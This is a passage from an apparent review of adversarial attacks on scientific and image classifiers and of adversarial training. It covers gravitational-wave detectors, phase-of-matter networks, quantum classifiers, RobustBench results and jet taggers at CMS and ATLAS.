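They then attacked the network by starting from three seconds of pure noise and running 256 gradient steps to make it falsely detect a merger within a chosen tenth of a second. Afterward, they subtracted the original noise from the result. If the network responded only to gravitational waves, the difference should look like a chirp. Sometimes it did, but in other cases it did not visibly resemble one. The attack also worked when they allowed only non-negative strain, kept the strain close to zero throughout, or set it to exactly zero for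 a quarter of a second around the supposed merger. The last result is less surprising because the attack could still change the strain outside that quarter second.

Gebhard's group showed examples but gave no success rate, and their attack did not limit the size of the perturbation. Even a small change would not prove that the classifier made a mistake, because real signals are small too, so the change has to be judged by its shape. Suppose the noise in every strain value has a standard deviation of 1. Two seconds of data from both detectors, at 2,048 values per second, then contain noise with an L2 length of about 90. A merger with a signal-to-noise ratio of 8, close to the usual threshold for further analysis, adds a change of length 8.

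A matched filter would do better on this test. Its output is a weighted sum of strain values, like the logit of a logistic classifier, with the waveform as the weights. The smallest L2 change that raises the output is therefore a faint copy of the waveform, so attacking the filter produces something that looks like a signal. Search software also requires the same waveform to match in both detectors at nearly the same time. Gebhard et al. conclude that a network alone can't establish a detection but can flag times for closer analysis. They warn that the false alarm rate may be hard to predict because the detector noise changes from hour to hour.

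### Training a detector against image generators

Jadhav, Shrivastava and Mitra (2023), in *Towards a robust and reliable deep learning approach*, tried to make a detector focus on the signal. They converted each second of strain into an image showing its strength at each time and frequency. They trained a network to turn a noisy image into the clean chirp it contained, then reused part of that network in a classifier, which reached 99.55% accuracy on validation data. To attack the classifier, they trained five networks to generate images that it would classify as signals. After about five passes through the training data, these generators produced images that had no recognisable chirp but scored above 0.99.

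These images don't start from a real recording, so they are more like the Gaussian noise that fooled Goodfellow's digit classifier than like adversarial examples. Many of them may also be impossible to produce from any recording, because neighbouring points in a time-frequency image come from overlapping stretches of strain and can't vary independently.

Jadhav and colleagues then trained the classifier and the generators together until the generated images looked like the chirps in the training data. The classifier remained about as accurate on real LIGO data. Its AUC for separating mergers from glitches, which are short bursts of detector noise, fell from 0.989 to 0.984, while its AUC for separating mergers from the background triggers of a matched-filter search rose from 0.976 to 0.989.

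The evidence that the retrained classifier is more robust is weaker, and comes mainly from the network's internal values, which became sparser and less repetitive. The researchers concede that each generator covers only a limited region of the possible images. Training new generators against the finished classifier would be a more direct test. As a safeguard outside the network, their search for real mergers also multiplies the scores from the two detectors, so a disturbance in only one of them can't produce a high combined score.

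### DINGO, a network that resisted small changes

In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) attacked DINGO, a network that estimates the properties of a merger's source instead of classifying data. Given strain that contains a merger, it returns a probability distribution over properties such as the masses of the black holes and their distance. The researchers tried to shift this distribution or cut off part of it with small changes to the data. They report that the output barely changed unless they altered the data significantly, but they give no figures.

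They offer two reasons. The training data are very noisy, which makes the network less likely to rely on fine details. The first layer also starts out with the principal components of clean gravitational-wave signals, the patterns that account for most of the variation among them, so it passes on only the part of a change that resembles a signal. The most damaging change is then a combination of signal patterns, much as it is for a matched filter.

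Noisy training data can't be the whole explanation. Gebhard's group also trained on signals in real detector noise, and their network still failed. Adding random noise to training images also did little to protect image classifiers. The first layer is a more convincing explanation, but separating the two effects requires training the same network with and without that layer and attacking both versions.

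DINGO failed when the attack had no limit on the size of the change. Dax and colleagues started from random noise and ran 400 gradient steps on a simpler version of the network. The network returned almost the same distribution as it did for GW150914, the first gravitational wave that LIGO detected, although the altered data looked different from the real recording.

A separate calculation exposed the mistake. For any proposed masses, distance and other properties $\theta$, physicists can compute the waveform and, from it, the probability $p(d|\theta)$ of the recorded data $d$. Dax's group draw samples $\theta_i$ from DINGO's distribution $q$ and give each one the weight

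$$w_i = \frac{p(d|\theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i|d)},$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the probability assigned to those properties before seeing the data. If DINGO's distribution is correct, all the weights are equal. If it is wrong, a few samples carry nearly all the weight. The sample efficiency, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / (n\sum_i w_i^2)$ for $n$ samples, measures this. Four samples with equal weights have an efficiency of 100%, but if one sample carries all the weight, the efficiency is 25%.

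The efficiency was 1.48% for the real GW150914 data and 0.006% for the altered data. With 100,000 samples, that is about 1,480 useful samples versus 6. A low value shows that the network's answer needs checking, but it doesn't prove that someone has tampered with the data. A few of the 42 real mergers in the same study had efficiencies of 0.1% or less, for reasons that can include detector faults and signals that don't fit the waveform model.

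*Adaptive Epsilon Adversarial Training for Robust Gravitational Wave Parameter Estimation* (Yang, Zhu and Zhang, 2024) reports a different result for a related network. Both networks are normalizing flows, which reshape a simple probability distribution into a complicated one. On simulated black-hole mergers, a single sign step with $\epsilon = 0.2$ raised the loss of Yang's network from 4.0 to over 12. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the network assigns to the true properties, so an increase of 8 means the density fell by a factor of about 3,000.

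A normalizing flow is therefore not inherently robust. It's hard to compare the two networks further because Dax's group give no figures for their small changes. The numbers in the 2024 preprint also need some caution, because the loss for an adversarially trained version under projected gradient descent is 6.4 in the abstract but 25 in the results section.

### One spin out of 900

The Ising model is a standard model of magnetism. In two dimensions, it is a grid of spins that each point up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to align. Below a critical temperature of 2.269, measured in units of the coupling between neighbours, most spins point the same way and the material is ferromagnetic. Above it, the spins are disordered and the material is paramagnetic.

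Jiang, Lu and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Phases of Matter*, trained a network to distinguish the ferromagnetic and paramagnetic phases in simulated grids of 900 spins, with an accuracy above 97%. A spin can't change by a small amount, so they chose which spins to flip using an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful candidates. In one ferromagnetic grid, flipping a single spin changed the network's classification from ferromagnetic, with 72% confidence, to paramagnetic, with 60% confidence. The magnetisation, which measures how far the spins align overall, fell only from 0.791 to 0.789.

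This grid was already close to the transition. In a very large grid, a magnetisation of 0.791 corresponds to a temperature of about 2.20, 3% below the critical value. But the network had also learned something wrong about the physics. Some positions affected its answer much more than others, although every spin counts equally towards the magnetisation. The flipped spin ranked fourth in influence, and flipping other highly ranked spins also changed the answer.

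Retraining on adversarial examples made the positions more equal in influence, reducing the standard deviation from 0.88 to 0.20. It also moved the network's estimate of the critical temperature from 2.255 to 2.268, almost the exact value. In this case, the network became both more robust and more physically accurate. That would be hard to demonstrate for ordinary photographs, where no formula defines the right answer.

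Galaxy classifiers have the same problem. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2021) tested networks that classify galaxies by shape, including on images with a single pixel changed. A cosmic ray or a faulty camera element can alter one pixel by accident, so this attack resembles a real fault more than a coordinated change to the whole image does.

### Phases that a small change can't alter

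Some phases of matter differ in a whole number called a topological invariant, which small disturbances don't change. Physicists calculate it by integrating over all the momenta an electron can have in the material. Jiang and colleagues trained a network on simulated data to distinguish three such phases, with invariants of 0, 1 and −2. It classified about 99% of the validation data correctly.

They then attacked a sample whose invariant was 0, using repeated gradient steps. After about eight steps, the network assigned a probability of about 98% to the phase with invariant 1. A direct calculation from the altered data still gave 0, so the attack had fooled the network without changing the true class. In tests on photographs, people have to judge whether the true class has changed.

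If the direct calculation is reliable, physicists may not need the network. But an earlier experiment showed that a similar network could recognise the phases even when much of the measured data was missing. Networks are most useful in such cases, but their answers are also harder to check.

### Quantum classifiers

A quantum classifier is a circuit of operations on qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Training adjusts the operations, and measuring some of the qubits at the end gives the class probabilities. Lu, Duan and Deng (2020), in *Quantum adversarial machine learning*, simulated such circuits on ordinary computers. Their tasks included telling handwritten 1s from 9s, with the 256 pixels of each image stored in the state of eight qubits, and recognising topological phases from simulated images of cold atoms.

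They measured the size of a change by the fidelity, which is 1 if the original and altered quantum states are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For states with real amplitudes, it is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so we can convert it into an approximate L2 change:

| Task | Attack | Average fidelity | Approximate L2 change, relative to the input | Accuracy under attack |
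| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits 1 and 9 | Three steps of 0.1 | 0.923 | 28% | 15.6% |
| Digits 1 and 9 | One sign step of 0.03 | 0.901 | 32% | 0% |
| Topological phases | Three steps of 0.01 | 0.988 | 11% | 31.6% |
| Topological phases | One sign step of 0.03 | 0.952 | 22% | 6.3% |

Without an attack, the accuracy was about 98% on the digits and 90% on the phases. The changes made by the attack are larger than a fidelity above 0.9 suggests. Their direction still matters, because random noise on the qubits reduced the accuracy only gradually, roughly in proportion to the loss of fidelity.

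The attacks in the table can alter all 256 values independently, which would be difficult in a laboratory. Lu's group also tried a more practical attack that only rotates individual qubits. After six steps, the classifier still got about 14% of the digits right, although the average fidelity had fallen to 0.2. The unrestricted attack had reduced accuracy to zero with fidelity still above 0.73. Limiting the attack to realistic changes therefore weakened it considerably, as it did for collider data.

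Adversarial images of digits made to attack ordinary networks also fooled a quantum classifier that recognised four digits. Images made using a convolutional network reduced the quantum classifier's accuracy from 92.0% to between 51.6% and 66.4%, depending on the attack. This transfer between classifiers with very different structures supports the view that both learn similar predictive patterns from the images.

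A quantum classifier can also take quantum states directly as input. Lu and colleagues used the lowest-energy states of a chain of eight spins, which are ferromagnetic or paramagnetic depending on the strength of a magnetic field. Ten attack steps reduced the classifier's accuracy from about 98% to zero, even for states far from the transition between the two phases. However, an altered state is usually no longer the lowest-energy state at any field strength, so its correct label is less clear than that of an altered digit.

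Lu's group cite a theoretical result by Liu and Wittek that the change needed to cause a mistake shrinks in inverse proportion to the dimension of the state space. This dimension doubles with each additional qubit, from 256 for eight qubits to more than $10^{15}$ for fifty. Classifiers on large quantum computers, the ones most likely to outperform ordinary computers, could therefore be the easiest to fool. Like the result for Gaussian inputs, this may not apply to data with more structure. The group's 2020 experiments used simulated circuits with few qubits, so they don't show how a large classifier on real quantum hardware would behave.

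### Why some networks resist and others fail

All of these networks could be fooled despite their high accuracy. The Ising network classified more than 97% of grids correctly even though it weighted the spins unequally, because a grid of aligned spins looks ferromagnetic under almost any positive weights. Ordinary training corrects only errors that affect the network's answers on the training examples, and unequal weights rarely change the answer for a typical grid.

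DINGO may have done better because its first layer starts from the physics instead of having to learn it. Jadhav's classifier was also first trained on clean signals, but its layers remained free to respond to other patterns. However, DINGO resisted only small changes, while Jadhav's generators could make changes of any size, so the comparison doesn't prove that the first layer makes the difference.

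The most dependable protection came from calculations outside the network. The magnetisation, the topological invariant and DINGO's sample weights all exposed wrong answers, because an attack on the network's weights doesn't affect the formulas. Collider physicists can't compute the probability of a jet's particles, since too many sequences of particle splittings could have produced them. They have to measure a tagger's efficiency on real events instead.

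## How does adversarial training work, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training alters inputs to fool the network throughout its training, and updates the weights on these altered inputs instead of the originals. It is the most successful defence so far. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that all competitive entries on RobustBench use it. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests published defences with AutoAttack. Adversarial training takes much longer than ordinary training and leads to more mistakes on unaltered inputs, and its protection is strongest against the kind of change used in training.

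### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest loss on the worst allowed version of each example:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i} \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} J\big(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big), \qquad S(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

Adversarial training can be written as a min-max problem. The inner maximization is an attack that looks for the perturbation within the allowed budget that most increases the loss, and the outer minimization trains the network to reduce that loss. Mądry and colleagues proposed this form in 2017. They could not solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so they used projected gradient descent as the best available approximation.

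With the attack settings that Huang and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image with ten steps of size 2/255, within an L-infinity budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, with the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights and update them.
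5. Take the next batch and attack the updated network from scratch.

The ten steps can cover a total of 20/255, more than the width of the allowed box. Adversarial training generates new examples at each update because those made against an earlier version of the network may no longer fool the current one.

The logistic classifier in the earlier worked example has weights (1.5, −2.0, 0.5), and a sign step with $\epsilon = 0.25$ moves the class-1 input (0.6, 0.1, 0.2) to (0.35, 0.35, −0.05). With a learning rate of 1 and the bias held at zero, an update on a class-1 input adds $(1-p)$ times that input to the weights. Ordinary training therefore adds 0.31 times the original input, while adversarial training adds 0.55 times the altered one.

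| | Weights | Sum of weight sizes | Logit of the original input | Logit after a new attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | (1.5, −2.0, 0.5) | 4.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Ordinary update | (1.69, −1.97, 0.56) | 4.22 | 0.93 | −0.13 |
| Adversarial update | (1.69, −1.81, 0.47) | 3.97 | 0.93 | −0.06 |

Both updates improve the classifier's output on the original input equally. The ordinary update also increases the total size of the weights, which makes attacks more effective, while the adversarial update shrinks the weight that the attack had used most. An attack on a logistic classifier lowers the logit of a class-1 input by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weight sizes, so adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with that penalty built in. No such formula exists for a deep network, so every update needs a new search for an attack.

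### Eleven gradients instead of one

Each attack step requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the weight update requires one more gradient. With ten attack steps, each update takes eleven gradient computations, so a training run that would have taken one day takes about eleven days.

With a single sign step, each weight update needs only two gradient computations. *Fast is better than free* (2020) showed that this can work if the step starts from a random point within the budget. RobustBench lists its network at 43.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.04% for the much larger network from Mądry's group. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reduces computation further by taking the input gradient and the weight gradient from the same backward pass. Its network, which has the same design as the one from Mądry's group, reached 41.47%.

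One-step training can also fail without warning. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network this way with a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy under projected gradient descent collapsed in the ninth epoch (pass through the training data). Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Such a network still resists the one-step attack it trained on, so the failure doesn't show in its training loss.

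The collapse is possible because a single step tests only one point in the allowed region. For example, the loss might be 0.1 at the original image, rise to 3 halfway to the edge of the budget, and fall back to 0.1 at the edge. The one-step attack jumps to the edge, where the loss is low, while an attack with ten short steps stops near the peak. A network can therefore lower its training loss by bending the loss surface instead of becoming robust.

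Lin traces the start of the collapse to altered training images that fail to mislead the classifier as the attack intended. These images are rare at first, but training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Suppressing them prevented the collapse in Lin's experiments. Another of Lin's methods disturbs the weights during training to break up what Lin calls "pseudo-robust shortcuts". Anyone using one-step training can at least detect the collapse by running a multi-step attack on a few held-out images after each epoch.

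### TRADES

The plain min-max objective trains only on altered inputs, and accuracy on the originals suffers. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES, a loss that handles accuracy and stability separately:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[ J\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} D\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i')\big) \Big], \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

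The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second is a divergence that measures how far an attack can move the network's probabilities $p$ from their original values, and $\beta$ is its weight. In the logistic example, the attack lowers the probability of class 1 from 0.69 to 0.45, so the first term is 0.37 and the divergence is 0.12. With $\beta = 1$, the first term makes up most of the loss. With $\beta = 6$, the weighted divergence is 0.70, almost twice the first term. The divergence doesn't depend on the label, so it is as low for a stable wrong answer as for a stable right one.

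On RobustBench, the original TRADES network has a robust accuracy of 53.08%, nine points more than Mądry's network of the same design, and a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) of 84.92%, about two points less. Raising $\beta$ should continue this exchange. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, found otherwise when they trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and compares each patch with every other, on CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images:

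| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 71.1% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 71.0% |
| 6 | 93.1% | 70.7% |

Raising the setting from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by two points and did not improve robustness. The best setting also depends on the network, since earlier work found that 5 was best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that most CIFAR-10 entries use.

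### Lost accuracy on unaltered inputs

The training objective itself causes some loss of accuracy. A network trained to resist attack stops using the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, even though those features help to predict the label. In the earlier example with two inputs, ignoring the fragile one lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy by about 15 points.

Papers on robust networks rarely report how large the loss is, because they compare their networks with other robust ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 RobustBench networks with ordinary ones instead:

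| Data and budget | Robust networks | Average gap to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design | Average gap between the ten most robust networks and the best ordinary one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |

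CIFAR-100 has photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, so the differences between classes are finer and a small change can more easily hide them.

Matching networks by design gives only an approximate comparison. For about half of the designs, nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained version, so Bunzel used the accuracy of a related design. If only exact matches are counted, the gap on CIFAR-100 becomes 14.0 points, and the gaps on the other datasets change by half a point or less. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks also trained on additional data, which most of the matched ordinary networks did not have, so adversarial training may reduce accuracy on that dataset by more than the comparison shows.

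On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, the best ordinary network is 99.5% accurate and the top RobustBench entry is 93.68% accurate, so the robust network makes about thirteen times as many mistakes.

### Overfitting and generated images

Adversarially trained networks overfit more than ordinary ones, as the CIFAR-10 network from Schmidt's group did, and the gap between their performance on training and test images widens during training. Huang and colleagues describe how robust accuracy on test images starts to fall partway through, while the training loss is still falling and clean accuracy is stable. Because clean accuracy doesn't reflect this decline, some researchers set aside 1,024 training images, attack them after every epoch, and keep the version of the network that does best on them.

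More training images help more, and a diffusion model can supply them. This type of generator learns to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture of a requested class. Wu's group trained the same vision transformer for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images, drawn from a pool of 50 million:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step projected gradient descent |
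| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together, which suggests that much of the apparent trade-off at 0% comes from a shortage of data. Transformers overfit small datasets particularly badly, so a WideResNet would probably gain less. The attack was weaker than AutoAttack, so the values in the last column are somewhat too high.

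The gain is surprising because the diffusion model learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. One possible explanation is that a network can memorise 50,000 images but not 50 million. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and doubt that they help mainly because they are realistic.

Huang's group trained classifiers to match the image labels and also the internal values of the diffusion model that generated the images. For a vision transformer trained on 50 million generated images, this raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.4 points.

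### Changes that the network did not train on

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a change of 0.031 to every value in an image. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows much less change in total, but an attack can spend it all on one value, which then moves by sixteen times the L-infinity limit. A network trained under one budget has no reason to be equally robust under the other. Huang and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 networks, all trained for 8/255, on both:

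| Network | Clean | L-infinity 2/255 | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet, no generated images | 84.6% | 78.6% | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| Larger WideResNet, 50 million generated images | 93.3% | 89.7% | 70.7% | 69.8% |
| Vision transformer, 50 million generated images | 94.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 72.0% |

Training against L-infinity changes partly protects against L2 changes too. An undefended network would get almost nothing right under an L2 attack of this size. The network in the second row scores about 15 points below the 85.0% that Wu and colleagues report for a WideResNet of the same size trained against L2 changes. Gains also carry over only in part, since robust accuracy rose by 15 points for L-infinity between the first two rows but by less than 8 for L2.

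Adversarial training also protects less against larger changes to the input. The vision transformer's accuracy falls by about 1.6 points for each additional 1/255 of change up to 2/255, and by about 3.3 points for each 1/255 between 2/255 and 8/255. The training objective doesn't include changes larger than 8/255, so it does nothing to slow the decline beyond that size.

In adversarial training, the choice of which errors to train the network on matters wherever the real disturbance isn't a norm-bounded change to pixels. Choosing well is harder when inputs have different units and precisions, as in particle physics.

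### The best robust accuracy in 2026

The CIFAR-10 figures in the table below are for an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and the ImageNet figure is for 4/255. All the robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack, except the one for MeanSparse on CIFAR-10, which was measured with a stronger attack.

| Network | Data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
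| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| MeanSparse WideResNet, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet, 300 million generated images, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Large vision transformer, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| MeanSparse Swin-L, 2024 | ImageNet | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The entry with 300 million generated images, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) by Bartoldson and colleagues, led the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 in April 2026. The vision transformer from Wu's group scored higher, but in the group's own test. Bartoldson's result came from scale, as a smaller version trained for 2,000 epochs reached 71.31%, and the record needed a larger network and 10,000 epochs. The record model's clean accuracy is higher than that of the undefended WideResNet,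 though the WideResNet had far less training and no generated images.

MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that removes small deviations of its internal values from their average. The CIFAR-10 version had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the highest in the table, but only 73.10% under an attack that worked around the added operation. The ImageNet figure was measured only with AutoAttack, so it could also be too high.

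*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher ImageNet figure, 71.0%, for a network with about a billion weights trained on about a billion images. The network also improved on earlier results by about 14 points against L2 attacks and about 13 points against L1 attacks (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes), although its training included neither type. On this evidence, enough scale also improves resistance to types of attack not used in training, but few groups could afford to repeat the training.

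### Why a quarter of attacked images still fool the best networks

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 30 points between 2017 and 2024 and by about one point after that. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to the way robustness grows with computation and found that it levels off at about 90%. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), their record network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train, and the formula predicts that reaching 90% would take about $10^{30}$. At $10^{18}$ operations a second, $10^{21}$ operations take 17 minutes and $10^{30}$ take about 32,000 years. The prediction extends the formula a billionfold beyond the data, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that scale alone won't get current methods to 90%.

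The missing 10% has a different explanation. Tests of robust accuracy treat any change within the budget as leaving the true class unchanged. When Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to classify attacked images, human accuracy also levelled off near 90%, because some of the images no longer fitted their original labels. CIFAR-10 photographs have only 32 × 32 pixels, and some are hard to recognise even before an attack. If an attack turns a blurred deer into what most people would call a horse, the test still counts "horse" as a wrong answer.

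This problem may grow as networks improve. An attack on an undefended network can succeed with a pattern that people don't notice, but an attack on a network that ignores such patterns has to change features that people use too. Some of the best networks' remaining errors would then be caused by flaws in the test. A smaller perturbation budget would avoid many of these errors, but the results would not be comparable with a decade of earlier ones.

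Neither explanation accounts for the gap of roughly 15 points between the records and the plateau. Overlap between the classes may explain part of it, since Zhang, Peng and Yang showed that overlap can make some robust error unavoidable even when the data distribution is known exactly. Another possible cause is that adversarial training narrows what a network represents. Huang's group measured how many independent directions in its internal values a network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. A plain adversarially trained network needed 14, while one that also learned to match the diffusion model needed 42 and was more accurate on both clean and attacked images. But adding generated images alone reduced the number to 11 and still improved robustness, so a network can become more robust without using more directions.

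### Robust networks and human categories

Adversarially trained networks resemble human vision in some respects. They respond more to the coarse structure of an image and less to fine texture. Several studies found that images optimised to change such a network's answer also affect people's judgements and the responses of neurons in monkeys. These results might suggest that robust networks categorise the world much as people do.

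Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four robust ImageNet networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from 42% to 62%. For each pair of networks, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "container ship". They made 1,008 of these pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

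| Predictor | Agreement with individual people's choices |
| --- | --- |
| A network, on pictures built to split it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The majority of the other nine viewers, on the same pictures | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all pictures | 67.3% on average |
| Another individual viewer, on all pictures | 81.3% on average |

The first row is less striking than it looks because the two networks always disagree. Exactly one matches any given person, so the average over the four networks has to be 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one network matched people more often than the others, but none did. The researchers confirmed with a simulation that a network whose probabilities matched people's would have scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

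The 17 other networks are better evidence of a general mismatch, because Reznik's group did not use them to make the pictures. They agreed with people more often than chance, but 14 points less often than people agreed with each other. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people significantly more often. The pictures are still biased toward disagreement, because the search kept only those that two robust networks had disagreed on, so the 14-point gap doesn't measure the mismatch on ordinary photographs.

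This result is consistent with the objective of adversarial training, which constrains a network's answers only within a short distance of each training image. The generated pictures lie outside those regions, yet people still classified them consistently. Earlier work with simpler images found that people tend to agree with a robust network when it disagrees with an ordinary one, so adversarial training seems to move a network's categories closer to human ones. Reznik and colleagues recommend measuring agreement with people directly, because high robust accuracy does not guarantee it.

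## Does adversarial training make jet taggers more reliable on real collisions?

In most comparisons CMS physicists have shown, adversarial training brought a jet tagger's results on simulated and real collisions closer together. Agreement improved greatly for jets from light quarks and gluons, but the results were mixed for jets from charm and bottom quarks. CMS now trains its main offline jet tagger this way, but it still has to correct its taggers with factors measured on real data.

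### A tagger trained only on altered jets

Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, trained a network to sort jets into bottom, charm and light (including gluons). They used about 11.5 million jets from a fast simulation configured for the ATLAS detector. The network had 184 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 units. The inputs describe the six tracks with the most significant displacement from the collision point, the secondary vertices and the jet as a whole.

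The attack was a single sign step. Stein's group had rescaled the inputs to a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.05 moves an input by 5% of its original standard deviation. They did not alter whole-number inputs, such as the number of tracks, or the placeholder values for missing measurements. They also capped each change at 25% of the original value. For example, if an input has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a value of 0.02, a budget of 0.05 would move it by 0.025, but the cap limits the change to 0.005. The attack did not recalculate inputs that depend on other inputs, so an altered jet can have inconsistent inputs.

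For adversarial training, they altered every jet with a budget of 0.01 and no cap. They evaluated both networks with two-way scores computed from the three class probabilities, such as $P(b)/(P(b)+P(\text{light}))$ for bottom against light. A jet with probabilities of 0.6 for bottom, 0.3 for charm and 0.1 for light scores 0.86 for bottom against light and 0.75 for charm against light.

The two networks performed almost equally on unaltered jets. Both had an AUC of 0.946 for bottom against light, and for charm against light the ordinary network had 0.759 and the adversarially trained one 0.757. A sign attack lowered the charm score's AUC by about 21%, to about 0.60, for the ordinary network and by 8.2%, to about 0.69, for the adversarially trained one. With a budget of 0.05, the attack lowered the ordinary network's AUC for bottom against light to 0.883, although the histograms of the inputs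 hardly changed. At a threshold that accepts 1% of light jets, the ordinary network would then keep 60% of bottom jets instead of 73%.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on photographs, but here the drop was very small. A likely reason is that the training perturbations were small. They were limited to a hundredth of each input's standard deviation, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is about an eighth of the pixels' standard deviation.

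Stein and colleagues also saved each network after every pass through the training data and attacked the saved versions. With more training, the ordinary network improved on unaltered jets but did worse on altered ones. The adversarially trained network showed this pattern only weakly.

Stein's group tested robustness only with one-step attacks, which can make a network look more robust than it is. When one-step training goes wrong, a network can do better on altered jets than on unaltered ones. The group report no sign of this, but they left stronger attacks to later work.

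### What happens to the loss around a jet

The group also examined which way the attack shifted the tracks' signed impact parameters, a measure of their displacement from the collision point. These tend to be positive in bottom-quark jets and roughly symmetric around zero in light jets. Against the ordinary network, a deliberately large attack shifted them mostly towards positive values in light jets and negative values in bottom jets, the opposite of the real difference between the two. Against the adversarially trained network, it shifted tracks about equally often in either direction.

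Stein's group suggest that adversarial training flattens the loss around each jet, which leaves the attack without a clear direction. A follow-up study, *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training* (Stein, 2023), tested this on one randomly chosen jet. Stein changed the jet's transverse momentum and its angle to the beam in 250,000 combinations and computed each network's loss for every combination. The ordinary network's loss was generally lower but changed with both quantities. The adversarially trained network's loss was flatter and did not change with the angle.

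The scan covered only one jet and two inputs, which are among the least useful for the task because the training weights gave them the same distribution in all three classes. It extended half a standard deviation in each direction, fifty times the perturbation limit used in training, so it shows the broad shape of the loss better than the region in which the network trained. A flat loss also doesn't prove robustness, because a one-step attack can fail when the gradient is uninformative. Attacks with many steps would help to show whether the network is robust or the gradient is uninformative.

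Stein concedes that natural processes don't depend on a network's gradient, so a test based on attacks favours the defence built against them. Stein had therefore also tried changes that don't depend on the gradient of the network under test, described in a CMS talk, *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS* (Stein, 2022). These were random noise, separate upward and downward shifts of all inputs, and jets altered to attack a different network. The adversarially trained network held up better in every case. Shifting all inputs together is closer to a calibration error than a gradient attack is, but the jets and the changes were all simulated.

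### DeepJet on collisions from 2017

The talk presented results that CMS also released as a note, and they include real collisions. CMS trained DeepJet, its tagger with more than 600 inputs, once in the ordinary way and once on jets altered by a sign step with a budget of 0.01. The altered versions again left whole numbers and padding untouched, and in the tests no input moved by more than 20%. The AUC values on simulated jets were:

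| Score | Ordinary, unaltered jets | Adversarial, unaltered jets | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarial, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom against light | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Charm against bottom | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.722 | 0.817 |
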